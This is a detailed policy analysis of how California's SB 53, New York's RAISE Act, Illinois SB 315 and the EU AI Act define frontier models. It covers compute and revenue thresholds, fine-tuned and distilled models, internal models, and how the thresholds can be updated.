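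SB 53's duties show why this idea is attractive. A company secures its computers, protects its whistleblowers and handles emergencies as an organisation, so it would be odd for those duties to depend on whether its latest model took 9 × 10^25 or 1.1 × 10^26 operations to train. The leading companies will also probably remain large even if their gains come from computation that a training threshold doesn't count.

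SB 53 adopts only part of Ball and Ramakrishnan's proposal. A company must first meet the compute test, and the revenue test then decides whether it has the heavier duties. If a company with $20 billion in revenue could match the best models with 9 × 10^25 operations, it would have no duties under SB 53. California added a company test without gaining the main benefit that Ball and Ramakrishnan claim for one. The July draft was closer to their proposal, because one large training run also brought in the company's other foundation models.

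Keeping the compute test answers one of the California Report's objections to measuring company size. A supermarket chain that trains a small model for its own use is not a frontier developer, however much it earns. The objection about small firms with powerful models remains. A startup could raise $3 billion from investors and train one of the best models in the world while earning $40 million a year. It would have to publish basic facts and report incidents, but it would not need a framework or have to publish any assessment of catastrophic risk. If its revenue passed $500 million in March 2027, the heavier duties would begin in January 2028, because the threshold applies to the previous calendar year's revenue. A startup that belonged to a large group would have those duties from the outset, since affiliates' revenue counts.

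Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI startups, defends this result in *To help AI startups compete use revenue based thresholds*. It argues that compute and training cost cannot separate small companies from large ones, because both are trying to build successful models, and that revenue better identifies which companies can bear a regulatory burden. That argument holds for a law with expensive duties, but it is a weak reason to exempt frontier developers from writing a safety framework. At the prices used earlier for SB 1047, a run of 10^26 operations cost about $38 million in 2026. A company that can pay for that can also afford to write down how it will keep the model safe. A company's revenue also has little to do with whether its model can help someone make a weapon.

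Revenue has practical strengths as a legal test. Companies already calculate it, auditors and tax authorities can check it, and a company knows last year's figure before it begins this year's training. On the working group's three practical questions, revenue does better than compute, which outsiders still find hard to verify.

### The RAISE Act as passed in June 2025

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act three months before California finished SB 53, and its definitions owed more to SB 1047. The Senate version was S6953-B. The text, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), gave two ways for a model to count as a frontier model:

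- its developer trained it with more than 10^26 operations, at a compute cost of more than $100 million; or
- its developer made it by "knowledge distillation" from such a model, at a compute cost of more than $5 million.

The RAISE Act defined knowledge distillation as using a larger model, or its output, to train a smaller one with similar capabilities. The New York State Senate's earlier text had no $5 million cost minimum, so it would have covered even cheap distilled models.

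The first route did not require a foundation model, so a huge model that could only predict the weather would have qualified. A model had to meet minimums for both compute and cost. As a reader of *RTFB the RAISE Act*, a commentary on the bill, noticed, this route therefore shared SB 1047's weakness that more models would fall outside the definition as hardware got cheaper.

The duties applied to a "large developer", meaning anyone who had trained at least one frontier model and had spent more than $100 million in total on compute to train such models. Anyone with a model that qualified under the first route had already spent that much, so the total mattered only for companies whose frontier models were all distilled.

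Because of that detail, the distillation clause would mainly have extended the law to smaller distilled models from companies that were already covered. A company that spent $6 million distilling a single model would have had a frontier model but no duties, because its spending was far below the $100 million total. It would have needed 17 such models to become a large developer. This undermines a common account of what the clause achieved. Lapowsky reports in *New York's governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act*, an article for Transformer, that its purpose was to keep companies like DeepSeek within the law.

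Unlike SB 53, the June text of the RAISE Act also barred large developers from releasing any frontier model that posed an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm. Critical harm meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage, through a weapon of mass destruction or a model's own criminal conduct.

### The version signed in March 2026

Governor Hochul signed the RAISE Act on 19 December 2025 on condition that the legislature amend it. The amendments passed as S8828 in the Senate and A9449 in the Assembly, and she signed them on 27 March 2026. S8828 (New York State Senate, 2026) repeals the original provisions and replaces them with definitions that match SB 53's almost word for word.

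| | Passed in June 2025 | Signed in March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Type of model | Any AI model | Foundation model |
| Training compute | More than 10^26 operations | More than 10^26 operations |
| Training cost | More than $100 million | No test |
| Distilled models | Included if they cost more than $5 million | No separate rule |
| Test for the heavier duties | More than $100 million spent on compute for frontier models | More than $500 million in revenue |
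| Ban on unreasonably risky releases | Yes | No |
| Maximum penalty | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

The bill texts are more reliable than summaries of them. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* gives the maximum penalty as $1 million per violation, but S8828 allows up to $3 million for later violations. Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025) reported that the incident rules cover "both big and small models", but they cover only companies, big or small, that have trained a big model.

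S6953-B was due to take effect about 19 March, 90 days after it became law and eight days before Hochul signed the amendments. The original definitions therefore seem to have been in force for about a week. The amended definitions take effect on 1 January 2027.

Commentators mostly described the amendments as a weakening, and the amendments did weaken the duties. Their effect on the definition of a frontier model was more mixed, because removing the cost test brought in models that the June text left out. The table below uses the same 2026 prices as before.

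| Company | RAISE Act as passed | SB 53 and amended RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue of $40 million; trains a general model with 5 × 10^26 operations for about $190 million | All duties | Basic duties |
| Revenue of $20 billion; trains a general model with 2 × 10^26 operations for about $77 million | None | All duties |
| Revenue of $40 million; distils one frontier model for $6 million | None | None |
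| Revenue of $20 billion; largest model took 9 × 10^25 operations | None | None |

### Why Hochul wanted California's wording

Hochul's stated reason, in an approval message quoted by Berman and Oberfield (2025) in *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation*, was that the bill put broad obligations on large models "without adequate specificity". This fairly describes the ban on releases, since a company could not be sure what risk a court would consider unreasonable. It does not explain the change in who was covered, because the original tests for compute and training cost were just as numerical as California's, and a developer could apply them at least as early.

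Consistency between states explains that change better. eWEEK's *NY Governor Seeks AI Safety Via RAISE Act Signing* (2025) quotes a statement that the law would create "a unified benchmark among the country's leading tech states". The industry group Tech:NYC (2025) welcomed the alignment as a step towards more consistent state laws. A week before the signing, President Trump had signed an executive order against state AI laws, which made a shared standard easier to defend than two different ones.

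Hochul also faced political pressure. According to Lapowsky, she first proposed replacing the whole bill with SB 53's text while a campaign group funded by Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president was attacking the bill's Assembly sponsor, Alex Bores. One unnamed source thought the group had scared her, but her spokesperson denied that donations influenced her decisions. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that she threatened a veto if the legislature refused her proposal, before she and Bores reached a compromise.

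The sponsors lost two provisions they had particularly wanted, according to City & State's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025): the ban on unsafe releases and a test based on compute costs, which would have covered well-funded companies with little revenue, including Chinese ones. A source told Lapowsky that the rewrite turned SB 53 from a floor into a ceiling, but Bores said the final deal proved SB 53 was "not the ceiling on AI safety". His claim holds for the duties, which are stricter in New York. Frontier developers there must report an incident within 72 hours rather than 15 days, and a reasonable belief that one has occurred is enough to start that period. Large developers must describe "in detail" how they handle risks, while California requires them to describe how they approach them. Large developers in New York must also file a disclosure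 statement with a new office in the Department of Financial Services.

On the definitions, however, New York followed California. It shortened the deadline for reporting incidents but adopted California's much narrower list of reportable incidents. The June version of the RAISE Act would have included the theft or escape of a model's weights if it was evidence of an increased risk of critical harm, even if nobody had been hurt.

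Some of the new text is imprecise. S8828 sets fines for operating a "large frontier model" without a disclosure statement, but it defines only "frontier model" and "large frontier developer". The drafters presumably meant a frontier model that belongs to a large frontier developer. The attorney general can seek penalties only from large frontier developers, so smaller frontier developers must report incidents but do not face those penalties if they fail to.

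### Illinois

Illinois became the third state with a frontier AI law when it enacted SB 315 in July 2026. The Center for Data Innovation groups it with SB 53 and the RAISE Act as a law on the most capable general-purpose models. It also notes that a bipartisan draft in the U.S. House would add a federal definition.

*Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (Morrison Foerster, July 2026) describes SB 315 as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. Illinois kept the focus on large developers and added a duty that California had dropped from SB 53. That shared focus does not show that Illinois copied California's definition, since New York's June 2025 text also used the terms "frontier model" and "large developer" but defined both differently. A company relying on its California classification in Illinois would still have to compare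 the two laws' compute thresholds, revenue tests and rules for counting affiliates.

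## Hard cases: modified, distilled, specialised and unreleased models

The EU and American laws treat each model as a separate product with one maker and a release date. But companies retrain each other's models, train small models on the output of large ones, and keep some models for their own use.

### When a modifier becomes a provider

Anyone can download an open-weight model, whose developer has published its parameters, and train it further. Under the EU AI Act, this can produce a new model, but the Act does not specify when. The European Commission's guidelines say that whoever modifies a model becomes the provider of a new one only if the modification significantly changes the original's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The indicative criterion is whether the modification uses more than a third of the original's training compute.

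If the original took 6 × 10^25 operations, the threshold is 2 × 10^25. A firm that adds 2.5 × 10^25 becomes a provider, and one that adds 1.5 × 10^25 does not. A modifier that doesn't know the original figure and can't estimate it uses a third of a legal threshold instead:

- a third of 10^25, or about 3.3 × 10^24, if the original is a systemic-risk model; or
- a third of 10^23, or about 3.3 × 10^22, if it is not.

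In this example the substitute is one-sixth of the real threshold, so a firm that adds 5 × 10^24 operations counts as a provider only if it cannot find out how much compute the original took.

The Commission chose a relative threshold because training a larger model on the same data takes more compute. Training on 100 billion tokens takes about 6 × 10^21 operations for a 10-billion-parameter model and ten times as many for a 100-billion-parameter model. A fixed threshold would therefore let people who modify small models train on more data before reaching it. For Llama 3.1 405B, the relative threshold is about 1.3 × 10^25 operations, which is equivalent to training on roughly 5 trillion more tokens.

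This makes sense for comparing modifications, but it seems inconsistent with the rules for new models. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained from scratch with 1.5 × 10^25 operations has high-impact capabilities. A company that uses the same amount of compute to improve a 6 × 10^25 model, and probably ends up with a better one, does not count as a provider under the criterion. Nor would another company have counted as one if it had carried out the phase that gave DeepSeek-R1 much of its reasoning ability, because that phase added only about a quarter to the earlier compute.

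The European Commission expects few modifications to meet the criterion at present. Its answers to common questions present the one-third figure almost as a fixed rule, but under the guidelines it is only indicative. A modification that used little compute but greatly increased a systemic risk could therefore still make whoever made it a provider.

A modifier that becomes a provider usually has to document only its own changes and data. But if the original was a systemic-risk model, the Commission presumes that the modified model also has high-impact capabilities. The modifier must then notify the Commission and meet the extra duties, because the original provider could not reasonably have foreseen how such a large modification would change the risks.

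As Orrick notes, the one-third rule applies only to downstream companies. The original provider's later work remains part of the same model, however much compute it takes. It can be hard to tell who has modified a model when a customer fine-tunes it on the provider's servers. The Commission would decide such cases individually, and suggests control over the model's parameters may be an important factor.

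SB 1047 used a fixed threshold for fine-tuning. One version, described in the California Assembly committee's analysis, applied to anyone who fine-tuned a covered model using at least 3 × 10^25 operations. A later version added a minimum cost of $10 million, according to Mowshowitz's *Guide to SB 1047*. The bill had earlier included a relative rule much like the EU's. Under an amendment that Mowshowitz reproduces, a model no longer counted as a derivative of the original once fine-tuning had used more than 25% of the original compute.

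SB 1047's fixed threshold was close to the EU's for models trained with just over 10^26 operations, but much stricter for larger ones. If the original model took 3 × 10^26 operations to train, a modifier reaches the EU threshold at 10^26 but would have reached SB 1047's at 3 × 10^25. As with the bill's main definition, falling prices would have loosened the rule, because 3 × 10^25 operations cost about $11 million in 2026 but would cost about $6 million in 2028.

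### Whose compute counts in California and New York?

SB 53 has no separate threshold for developers who modify existing models. It only has a rule that adds later training to the original run, which works well when one company does all the training. But if a small firm downloads an open-weight model trained with 1.5 × 10^26 operations and fine-tunes it with 10^22, less than a ten-thousandth as much, the law does not make clear whether that firm becomes a frontier developer.

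The answer depends on two clauses, which the legal database Counsel Stack reproduces. Under the cumulative clause, a model's compute includes the original training run and any modifications "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model". The second clause defines a frontier developer by the compute that "the person has used, or intends to use".

On the broad reading, the small firm is covered because its version inherits the original 1.5 × 10^26 operations. Curl, a law student who advises New Mexico's attorney general, thinks the statute seems to require this reading (*California Enacted AI Bills. Now Officials Must Define Them*, 2025). He points out that Airbnb could then become a frontier developer by fine-tuning Alibaba's Qwen for customer service. He adds that Alibaba had not disclosed how much compute it used to train Qwen, so neither Airbnb nor a regulator could be sure whether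 the model was above the threshold. Curl was concerned with companies with more than $500 million in revenue, but the same reading would give the small firm the basic duties, such as reporting incidents.

The narrow reading counts only the company's own compute towards its status. Out of Control's *More on SB 53*, a newsletter article written before the bill passed, concluded from the words "the person has used" that companies have no obligations when they fine-tune someone else's model. A reader objected in the comments that the bill required developers to include the original training run.

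The narrow reading fits the text better. The cumulative clause makes the fine-tuned version a frontier model, but it does not mean that the small firm used the compute in another company's training run. If it did, the words "the person has used" would add very little. The broad reading is still arguable because the definition of a frontier developer refers back to the compute threshold, which includes the cumulative rule.

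Under the narrow reading, a frontier model can also have no frontier developer. Suppose one company trains a model with 7 × 10^25 operations and publishes it, and another company trains it further with 4 × 10^25. The result is a frontier model, at 1.1 × 10^26 operations, but neither company has used enough compute to be a frontier developer. Curl worries more generally that businesses such as Cursor and Harvey could deploy models near the frontier with little oversight. He proposes counting all the compute but covering only companies with a substantial AI development business. That would exclude Airbnb, but the statute contains no such test.

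California's Department of Technology can only recommend that the legislature change the definition, although Curl assumed the department could update it directly. Its first recommendations are due by 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's list of required reports. New York copied both clauses, so the same dispute could arise there. Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), a law firm's guide, advises companies that fine-tune or retrain frontier models to assess whether the law covers them. That advice is prudent but does not settle which reading is right.

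Out of Control also raised the concern that the original developer would have to publish a new report whenever a stranger substantially modified its model. This seems less likely, because the duty arises when a frontier developer deploys a modified version, and a stranger's release is not the original developer's deployment.

### Judging a new model by its behaviour

All these rules use compute to decide when a modification matters. *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models* (Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues, 2025) instead proposes measuring how much the model's behaviour has changed. It is another of the Joint Research Centre's six outside reports.

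Pacchiardi and colleagues prefer to test the original and the modified model in four broad areas of ability, then add up the differences. Suppose the original scores 3 in every area. One modified version scores 3.5 in all four, and another scores 5 in one area and 3 in the rest. Both have changed by 2 points in total. The researchers also considered using only the largest single change, which would be 0.5 for the first version and 2 for the second. They chose the total because it counts every area and can track a series of modifications. A regulator worried about one dangerous ability might prefer the largest change.

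The other method compares answers to individual questions. Two models can both get 70% of a test right but make different mistakes, so their ability scores match while their answers do not. The study measures agreement with:

agreement score = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

If two versions agree at a rate of 0.8 and would agree at a rate of 0.6 by chance, the score is 0.5. A score of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than two independent models of the same accuracy would show. The score depends heavily on the choice of questions, so Pacchiardi and colleagues think ability scores suit general-purpose models better. They still see a use for individual answers when a regulator cares about one field.

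A behavioural test could catch a modification that takes little compute but has large effects, and exclude one that takes a lot of compute but changes little. It could also cover quantisation, which stores a model's parameters less precisely and can alter its behaviour with almost no training. But ability scores could miss a modification that leaves a model's skills intact and makes it comply with requests it used to refuse. Pacchiardi and colleagues suggest measuring such tendencies too, but leave that for later work.

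The method also requires a finished model, extensive tests and a threshold. Pacchiardi and colleagues decline to set the threshold because they regard it as a policy choice. They accept that compute might serve as a simpler proxy, but only after experiments show how well it predicts changes in behaviour for each common type of modification. The Commission based its one-third figure on how it expected modifications to change behaviour, and it cites no such experiments.

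### Distilled models

Distillation trains a "student" model to imitate a "teacher", usually a larger and more capable one. The student can come close to the teacher's ability with far less training compute, so it is a hard case for any compute threshold.

The original RAISE Act's distillation clause covered only some student models. The New York State Senate's text limited it to "supervised" techniques, in which a model learns from examples of the right output. The New York State Senate's later version shows that the teacher model also had to qualify through its own compute and cost. The clause therefore did not cover a model distilled from another distilled model, however capable it was.

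Cooley confirms that New York has removed the clause, so a distilled model is now a frontier model in either state only if its own training uses more than 10^26 operations. The rule for adding earlier compute probably doesn't change this, because a student trained from scratch is not a modification of its teacher. Curl suggests that California may need to count the teacher's compute, though he admits that this would blur the line between models and that the compute would be hard to trace.

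The EU's rules for counting a student model's training compute include the compute a teacher model uses to generate private data for it, but not the compute used to train the teacher. Suppose a teacher with 400 billion parameters generates 2 trillion tokens, and a student with 30 billion parameters trains on them. Generating the data takes about 1.6 × 10^24 operations, and training the student takes about 3.6 × 10^23. Generating the data accounts for four-fifths of the total, which is roughly 2 × 10^24 operations and well below the systemic-risk threshold.

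The student could still be a systemic-risk model if it matched the most advanced models, or if the Commission designated it. Its status is less clear when a provider distils its own model. The Commission mentions distillation among the techniques that make it hard to say where one model ends, and treats a provider's later work on a model as part of the same model. That suggests the student could inherit its teacher's classification. But if the student has its own large pre-training run, the provider can argue that it is a separate model.

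### Specialised models

A model that only designs proteins might still help someone make a toxin more dangerous. If it were trained with 5 × 10^22 operations, it would fall below every threshold in the three laws, and even below the 10^23 operations that President Biden's revoked order set for models trained on biological data.

Training a protein-design model with more compute would not bring it under these laws, because they also require generality. In the EU, a model that can only design proteins is not a general-purpose model, for the same reason that the speech-transcription model in the Commission's example is not. The Commission cannot designate it either, because it can designate only general-purpose models. California and New York require a frontier model to be a foundation model, and a protein model trained with 10^27 operations would probably not be general enough to count as one.

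This limit is reasonable for a law on general models, which may need different precautions from laboratory software. But help with biological weapons is the first danger listed in the two states' definition of catastrophic risk. That definition excludes information already public from a source other than a foundation model. A public protein model is arguably such a source. If so, its release could narrow what a frontier developer has to treat as a catastrophic risk, even though neither law covers the protein model.

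If a provider fine-tunes its own general-purpose model for biology, the EU rules treat the result as the same model, so it keeps its classification. If another company does the fine-tuning, Pacchiardi and colleagues note that the change could affect whether the model still counts as general-purpose or as a systemic risk.

### Models that stay inside the company

The EU AI Act places duties on companies that put models on the EU market, which normally means supplying them to someone else. But the Commission's examples also include using a model for internal processes that are essential to a product or service for third parties, or that affect people's rights in the EU. A bank that built a general-purpose model and used it only to decide on loans in France would therefore be a provider, even if no customer interacted with the model.

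A model that a laboratory uses only to develop its next model is harder to classify. The laboratory could rely on the exclusion for research and development before release. The Commission could answer that the work is essential to a commercial product, particularly if the internal model writes much of that product's code or training data. Andrš (2026) warns companies in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* not to assume that models kept in-house are outside the Act. OpenAI reported that a research model it used only internally had the largest confirmed role in one of the summer's break-ins, at Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models.

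Because the Commission interprets "a single model" broadly, it can also treat an internal version as part of a model already on the market if both come from the same pre-training run. It can then apply the duties throughout the model's development. This would not work for an internal model with its own pre-training run. The Court of Justice could disagree with the Commission on any of these points.

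The American laws deal with unreleased models more directly, because a company can become a frontier developer just by training a model. It must publish a transparency report only when it deploys a model, which means making the model available to a third party. Access given mainly for development or evaluation does not count as deployment. A large frontier developer's framework must also cover risks from internal use. In California, such a company must send the state summaries of its assessments of those risks every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that it sets (Mayer Brown, 2025).

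New York's amended law, *An Act to amend the general business law* (New York State Senate, 2026), requires the state to agree to any different schedule. It also prohibits a large frontier developer from developing or operating a frontier model in New York without a current disclosure statement, whether or not it releases the model. The law applies only to models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state. It exempts academic research at accredited New York colleges and universities, while California has no comparable exemption.

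Smaller companies have much lighter duties while a model remains internal. A startup with $40 million in revenue could train a model using 5 × 10^26 operations and use it in-house for a year without publishing anything or sending either state a risk assessment. It would still have to report critical safety incidents.

### Five invented models

The table assumes that each company has no other models or affiliates, and that the first four sell their models in the EU, California and New York. The New York column is based on the rules that take effect on 1 January 2027.

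| Model and company | EU AI Act | SB 53 | Amended RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Lightly modified.** Revenue of $20 million; adds 10^22 operations to another company's general model of 1.5 × 10^26 | Not a new provider; the threshold is 5 × 10^25 | Disputed: no duties on the narrow reading, basic duties on the broad one | Same dispute |
| **Heavily modified.** Revenue of $3 billion; adds 3 × 10^25 operations to another company's general model of 6 × 10^25 | Provider of a systemic-risk model; the threshold is 2 × 10^25 | Not covered; the total is 9 × 10^25 | Not covered |
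| **Distilled.** Revenue of $1 billion; general model of 2 × 10^24 operations, well behind the best, with another company's model as teacher | Provider of a general-purpose model, with no presumption of systemic risk | Not covered | Not covered |
| **Specialised.** Revenue of $50 million; protein-design model of 5 × 10^22 operations | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| **Unreleased.** Revenue of $10 billion; general model of 4 × 10^26 operations, which the company trains in California and only its researchers there use | Unclear; depends on whether the work is essential to a product or service for others, or affects rights in the EU | Large frontier developer, but no transparency report until deployment | Not covered unless the company develops or operates the model partly in New York |

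## How the definitions can be updated

The EU's standard of "high-impact capabilities" rises with the best models, but the compute threshold that stands in for it stays at 10^25 operations. In 2023, the largest model in the database of Epoch AI, a research group that estimates how much compute developers use, was Google's Gemini Ultra, at about 5 × 10^25. Four models exceeded the threshold. By April 2025, Kumar and Manning report, Epoch counted about 30, two of them above 10^26. A model just over the threshold therefore used about a fifth as much compute as the largest model in 2023, but less than a tenth as much by April 2025.

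The American threshold of 10^26 covers more models over time too, but this has less effect because the heavier duties in California and New York also depend on a company's revenue. If the number of frontier models grows tenfold but the same few companies make them, the number of companies with those duties hardly changes.

It is unclear whether correcting the drift means raising or lowering the threshold. Erben and colleagues point out that better algorithms let developers reach a given level of ability with less compute, which is a reason to lower it. But society also learns to defend itself against familiar dangers, and regulators can examine only so many models, which are reasons to raise it. Article 51(3) of the Act requires the Commission to amend the threshold when necessary for it to "reflect the state of the art". That phrase suggests raising the threshold as the largest models grow,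 but the article also lists algorithmic improvements as a reason for a change, so the Commission could probably justify lowering it too.

### Who can change the numbers

The Commission can change the EU threshold by a delegated act, a measure that amends specified details of a law without going through the full legislative process. Article 97 sets out the procedure:

1. The Commission consults experts whom the member states have chosen.
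2. It adopts the act and notifies the European Parliament and the Council, where the member states' governments vote.
3. Either body can object within three months, and either can extend that period by another three.
4. If neither objects, the new threshold takes effect.

An objection requires a majority of all members of the Parliament or a qualified majority in the Council, so one or two governments that oppose a change cannot block it. Neither body can rewrite the act, but either can revoke the Commission's power to make such changes.

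SB 1047 would have given California a yearly deadline for resetting its definition, whereas the European Commission has to act only "when necessary".

SB 53 originally gave the attorney general a similar power, but it was removed. Instead, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the Department of Technology must assess recent evidence every year and recommend to the legislature whether to update the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer".

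This mandate is broader than the one in SB 1047 because the department can recommend changing the revenue threshold as well as the compute threshold. But only the legislature can adopt its recommendations. If the department proposes a change in its first report, due by 1 January 2027, and the legislature passes an ordinary bill that autumn, the change would take effect on 1 January 2028. Compute for the leading models has been growing four- to fivefold a year, so the largest training runs would by then be several times bigger than those the department had studied. In return, officials cannot change which developers have duties without a vote by elected legislators.

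New York also wrote its thresholds into the statute. The new office in its Department of Financial Services collects disclosure statements, but an agency's rulemaking power does not normally let it replace a number the legislature chose. New York rewrote the RAISE Act's definitions within about 14 weeks of the governor's signature, but only because she had made the changes a condition of signing. If either state updates its threshold alone, companies will again have to apply two definitions.

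| Law | Who changes the compute threshold | When | Who can stop the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | The Commission, by delegated act | When necessary | Parliament or Council, within three to six months |
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | Government Operations Agency, by regulation | Every year from 2027 | Board of Frontier Models |
| SB 53 | The legislature, with yearly advice from the Department of Technology | When it passes a bill | The governor, by veto |
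| Amended RAISE Act | The legislature | When it passes a bill | The governor, by veto |

### The unfinished EU review

In principle, the European Commission can update its definitions more easily than the other two regulators whose laws are in force or about to be, because it needs no new legislation. It has been discussing a change since at least the summer of 2025.

That July, Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* that the Commission would brief member states on its plans at a European AI Board meeting on 18 September. France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to reduce the burden on their own companies. Experts including the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio supported a revision together with a rebuttal mechanism. Article 52 already has one, so they presumably wanted something easier to use. The Commission preferred to keep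 the threshold separate from its wider effort to simplify EU digital law.

The simplification went ahead first. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act EN Omnibus Redline*, a marked-up copy of the Act, dates the Commission's proposed amendments to 19 November 2025.

The Commission's internal note of February 2026 gave systemic-risk criteria a low priority but, according to LexisNexis, listed a review of the compute threshold among the year's priorities. Bertuzzi (2026) also reported the delay to the criteria in *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation*. This combination is awkward because the Commission can raise the threshold more safely if it has another way to find powerful models below it, and the delayed criteria are the main alternative.

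Bertuzzi reported that by April 2026 experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update the threshold, but it had not committed to doing so. He called the question an early test of whether the Act could keep up with the market and still be predictable for companies.

The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a regularly updated timeline, records that the Parliament and the Council adopted the simplification package on 29 May. When the European Commission gained its enforcement powers in August, it described the companies concerned, in *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*, as providers of "the most advanced models". The category is meant to contain those models, but in the Commission's consolidated text from July the presumption still begins at 10^25, a figure from 2023.

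The Commission has apparently not announced a new figure since then. If it adopted one in December 2026, the change would normally take effect in March 2027, or in June if the Parliament or the Council asked for more time.

### How many models the thresholds catch

Kumar and Manning published a forecast in April 2025 of how many models would exceed each threshold by the end of 2028. They started with the total compute available for AI and worked down to individual models:

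1. They projected that the total would grow about 4.1-fold a year. This is a weighted average of a detailed forecast of 3.4-fold growth and the 6.3-fold growth in training compute from 2017 to 2023, with three times as much weight on the lower figure.
2. They assigned 40% of the total to training models for release in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028. The rest would go to experiments, answering users' requests and other work.
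3. They divided the training compute among models of different sizes, following the pattern from 2017 to 2023. In 2023, for example, models within a factor of ten of the largest used about 90% of it.
4. They drew models at random from each size range until they had used up its compute, and ran the whole simulation 1,000 times with varying assumptions. One of these was the largest model's share of a year's training compute, which they varied between 5% and 50%.

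The table gives the median number of models by the end of each year and, in brackets, the range that contains 90% of the simulations.

| End of year | Above 10^25 | Above 10^26 |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 23 (18–27) | 0 |
| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) |
| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) |
| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) |
| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) |

Kumar and Manning tested the method on 2020 to 2023, and the actual counts all fell within its ranges. This is a weak test because they built the model from data on those same years.

 

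The end of 2024 is a better check on the forecast. The median forecast was 23 models above 10^25, and Epoch counted 24, although Kumar and Manning had set the size of that year's largest model to match the real one. By mid-April 2025 Epoch had counted 30, including six from the previous two months. At that pace the total would have reached about 55 by the end of the year, which is above the median forecast but within the range. Bertuzzi reported that tens of models would soon pass the threshold, which is consistent with the median increase of 32 for 2026 but is not a count. An outside count will take time, because Epoch adds models to its database some months after their release and few developers publish their training compute.

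The ranges also understate the uncertainty. Epoch's database includes only notable models, so the medians are probably too low. Erben and colleagues used Epoch's data to make their own projection for dates between August 2025 and August 2026, which ranged from 25 to 2,007 models. The lower figure was below Epoch's count from April 2025.

Some of these models would fall outside the EU Act because developers will never offer them in Europe. The totals are still large relative to the regulator's staff. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*, relays a New York Times report that the AI Office's safety unit has only about 40 people. The median forecast for the end of 2026 amounts to nearly two models per person in that unit.

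### Raising the threshold to 10^26

Erben and colleagues recommend raising the EU threshold to 10^26. They argue that 10^25 catches too many models, including older ones that probably pose no systemic risk, and that the threshold should cover only the 10 to 20 most advanced. The table below uses the forecast to check how long a threshold of 10^26 would do that. Its first two columns of figures are approximate because they are differences between the yearly medians.

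| Year | New models above 10^25 | New models above 10^26 | New models within a factor of ten of the largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 22 | 7 | 14 |
| 2026 | 32 | 17 | 15 |
| 2027 | 40 | 23 | 16 |
| 2028 | 48 | 34 | 15 |

A threshold of 10^26 would have met the target in 2026. By 2027 it would cover about as many new models as 10^25 did in 2025, so a tenfold increase offsets roughly two years of growth in the number of models covered. The Commission has already lost part of that time, since a new threshold could hardly take effect before spring 2027.

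Models between the current and proposed thresholds, such as Llama 3.1 405B, would no longer be presumed to have high-impact capabilities. The Commission would have to identify any that matched the most capable models without official benchmarks, which it has postponed. The French and German argument for a higher threshold, which is that it would relieve local companies, doesn't address this problem. The threshold needed for that relief depends on how much compute those companies use, which reveals little about how much compute it takes to produce dangerous capabilities.

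### Following the largest model

A threshold could instead move automatically. In Kumar and Manning's example, a regulator identifies the largest existing model at the start of each three-month period. The rules then cover any model trained in that period that is larger than that model or within a factor of ten of it. The median forecast is that this would cover 14 to 16 new models a year from 2025 to 2028, with a 90% range of 6 to 35. Narrowing the band to a factor of about three would cover 6 to 8 a year, and widening it to a factor of about 32 would cover 20 to 24.

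The steady count suits a regulator with a fixed number of staff, but it means one company's spending can greatly affect everyone else's duties. If the largest model took 8 × 10^26 operations, the threshold is 8 × 10^25. If a company then trains a model with 3 × 10^27, the threshold rises to 3 × 10^26. The next model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations, whether from that company or a rival, then falls outside the rules, although it is no safer than it would have been under the old threshold.

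Erben and colleagues warn that leading laboratories might time their disclosures to influence such a threshold. They suggest basing it on the trend across several frontier models, which would make it harder to manipulate but would not help with a model that reaches the frontier through better algorithms and little compute. Kumar and Manning add that the choice depends on whether risk comes from the absolute amount of compute or from a model's distance from the frontier. If it comes from the absolute amount, a threshold that keeps rising will eventually exempt dangerous models.

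A literal rule covering the 20 most advanced models would have the same problem. If 30 models were dangerous, it would miss ten, and if only three were, it would cover 17 unnecessarily. Erben and colleagues avoid this rigidity by treating 10 to 20 as a target for whoever sets the number. They recommend reviews twice a year in their summary, but lean towards continuous assessment by a permanent body in their fuller discussion. Under Article 97, twice-yearly reviews could each start before the previous change had taken effect.

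### What a developer can know in advance

A moving threshold stays closer to the meaning of "frontier" than a fixed one, but it can make it harder for a company planning a training run to know whether its model will exceed the threshold. Erben and colleagues estimate that companies plan their infrastructure 3 to 12 months before training starts, and that training takes another 2 to 6 months. A company may therefore have to predict the threshold up to 18 months ahead. If a threshold tied to the largest model grew four- to fivefold a year, it would rise about eight- to elevenfold over 18 months.

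The uncertainty is limited because a threshold tied to the largest model yet trained can rise but never fall. A company whose planned model is below today's threshold can be sure that it will stay below. Only companies above the threshold have to guess, and at worst they prepare for duties they turn out not to have. A rule for the top 20 models in each period offers no such assurance, since a model could enter the group because rivals had delayed theirs. A threshold that regulators may lower when algorithms improve doesn't offer it either.

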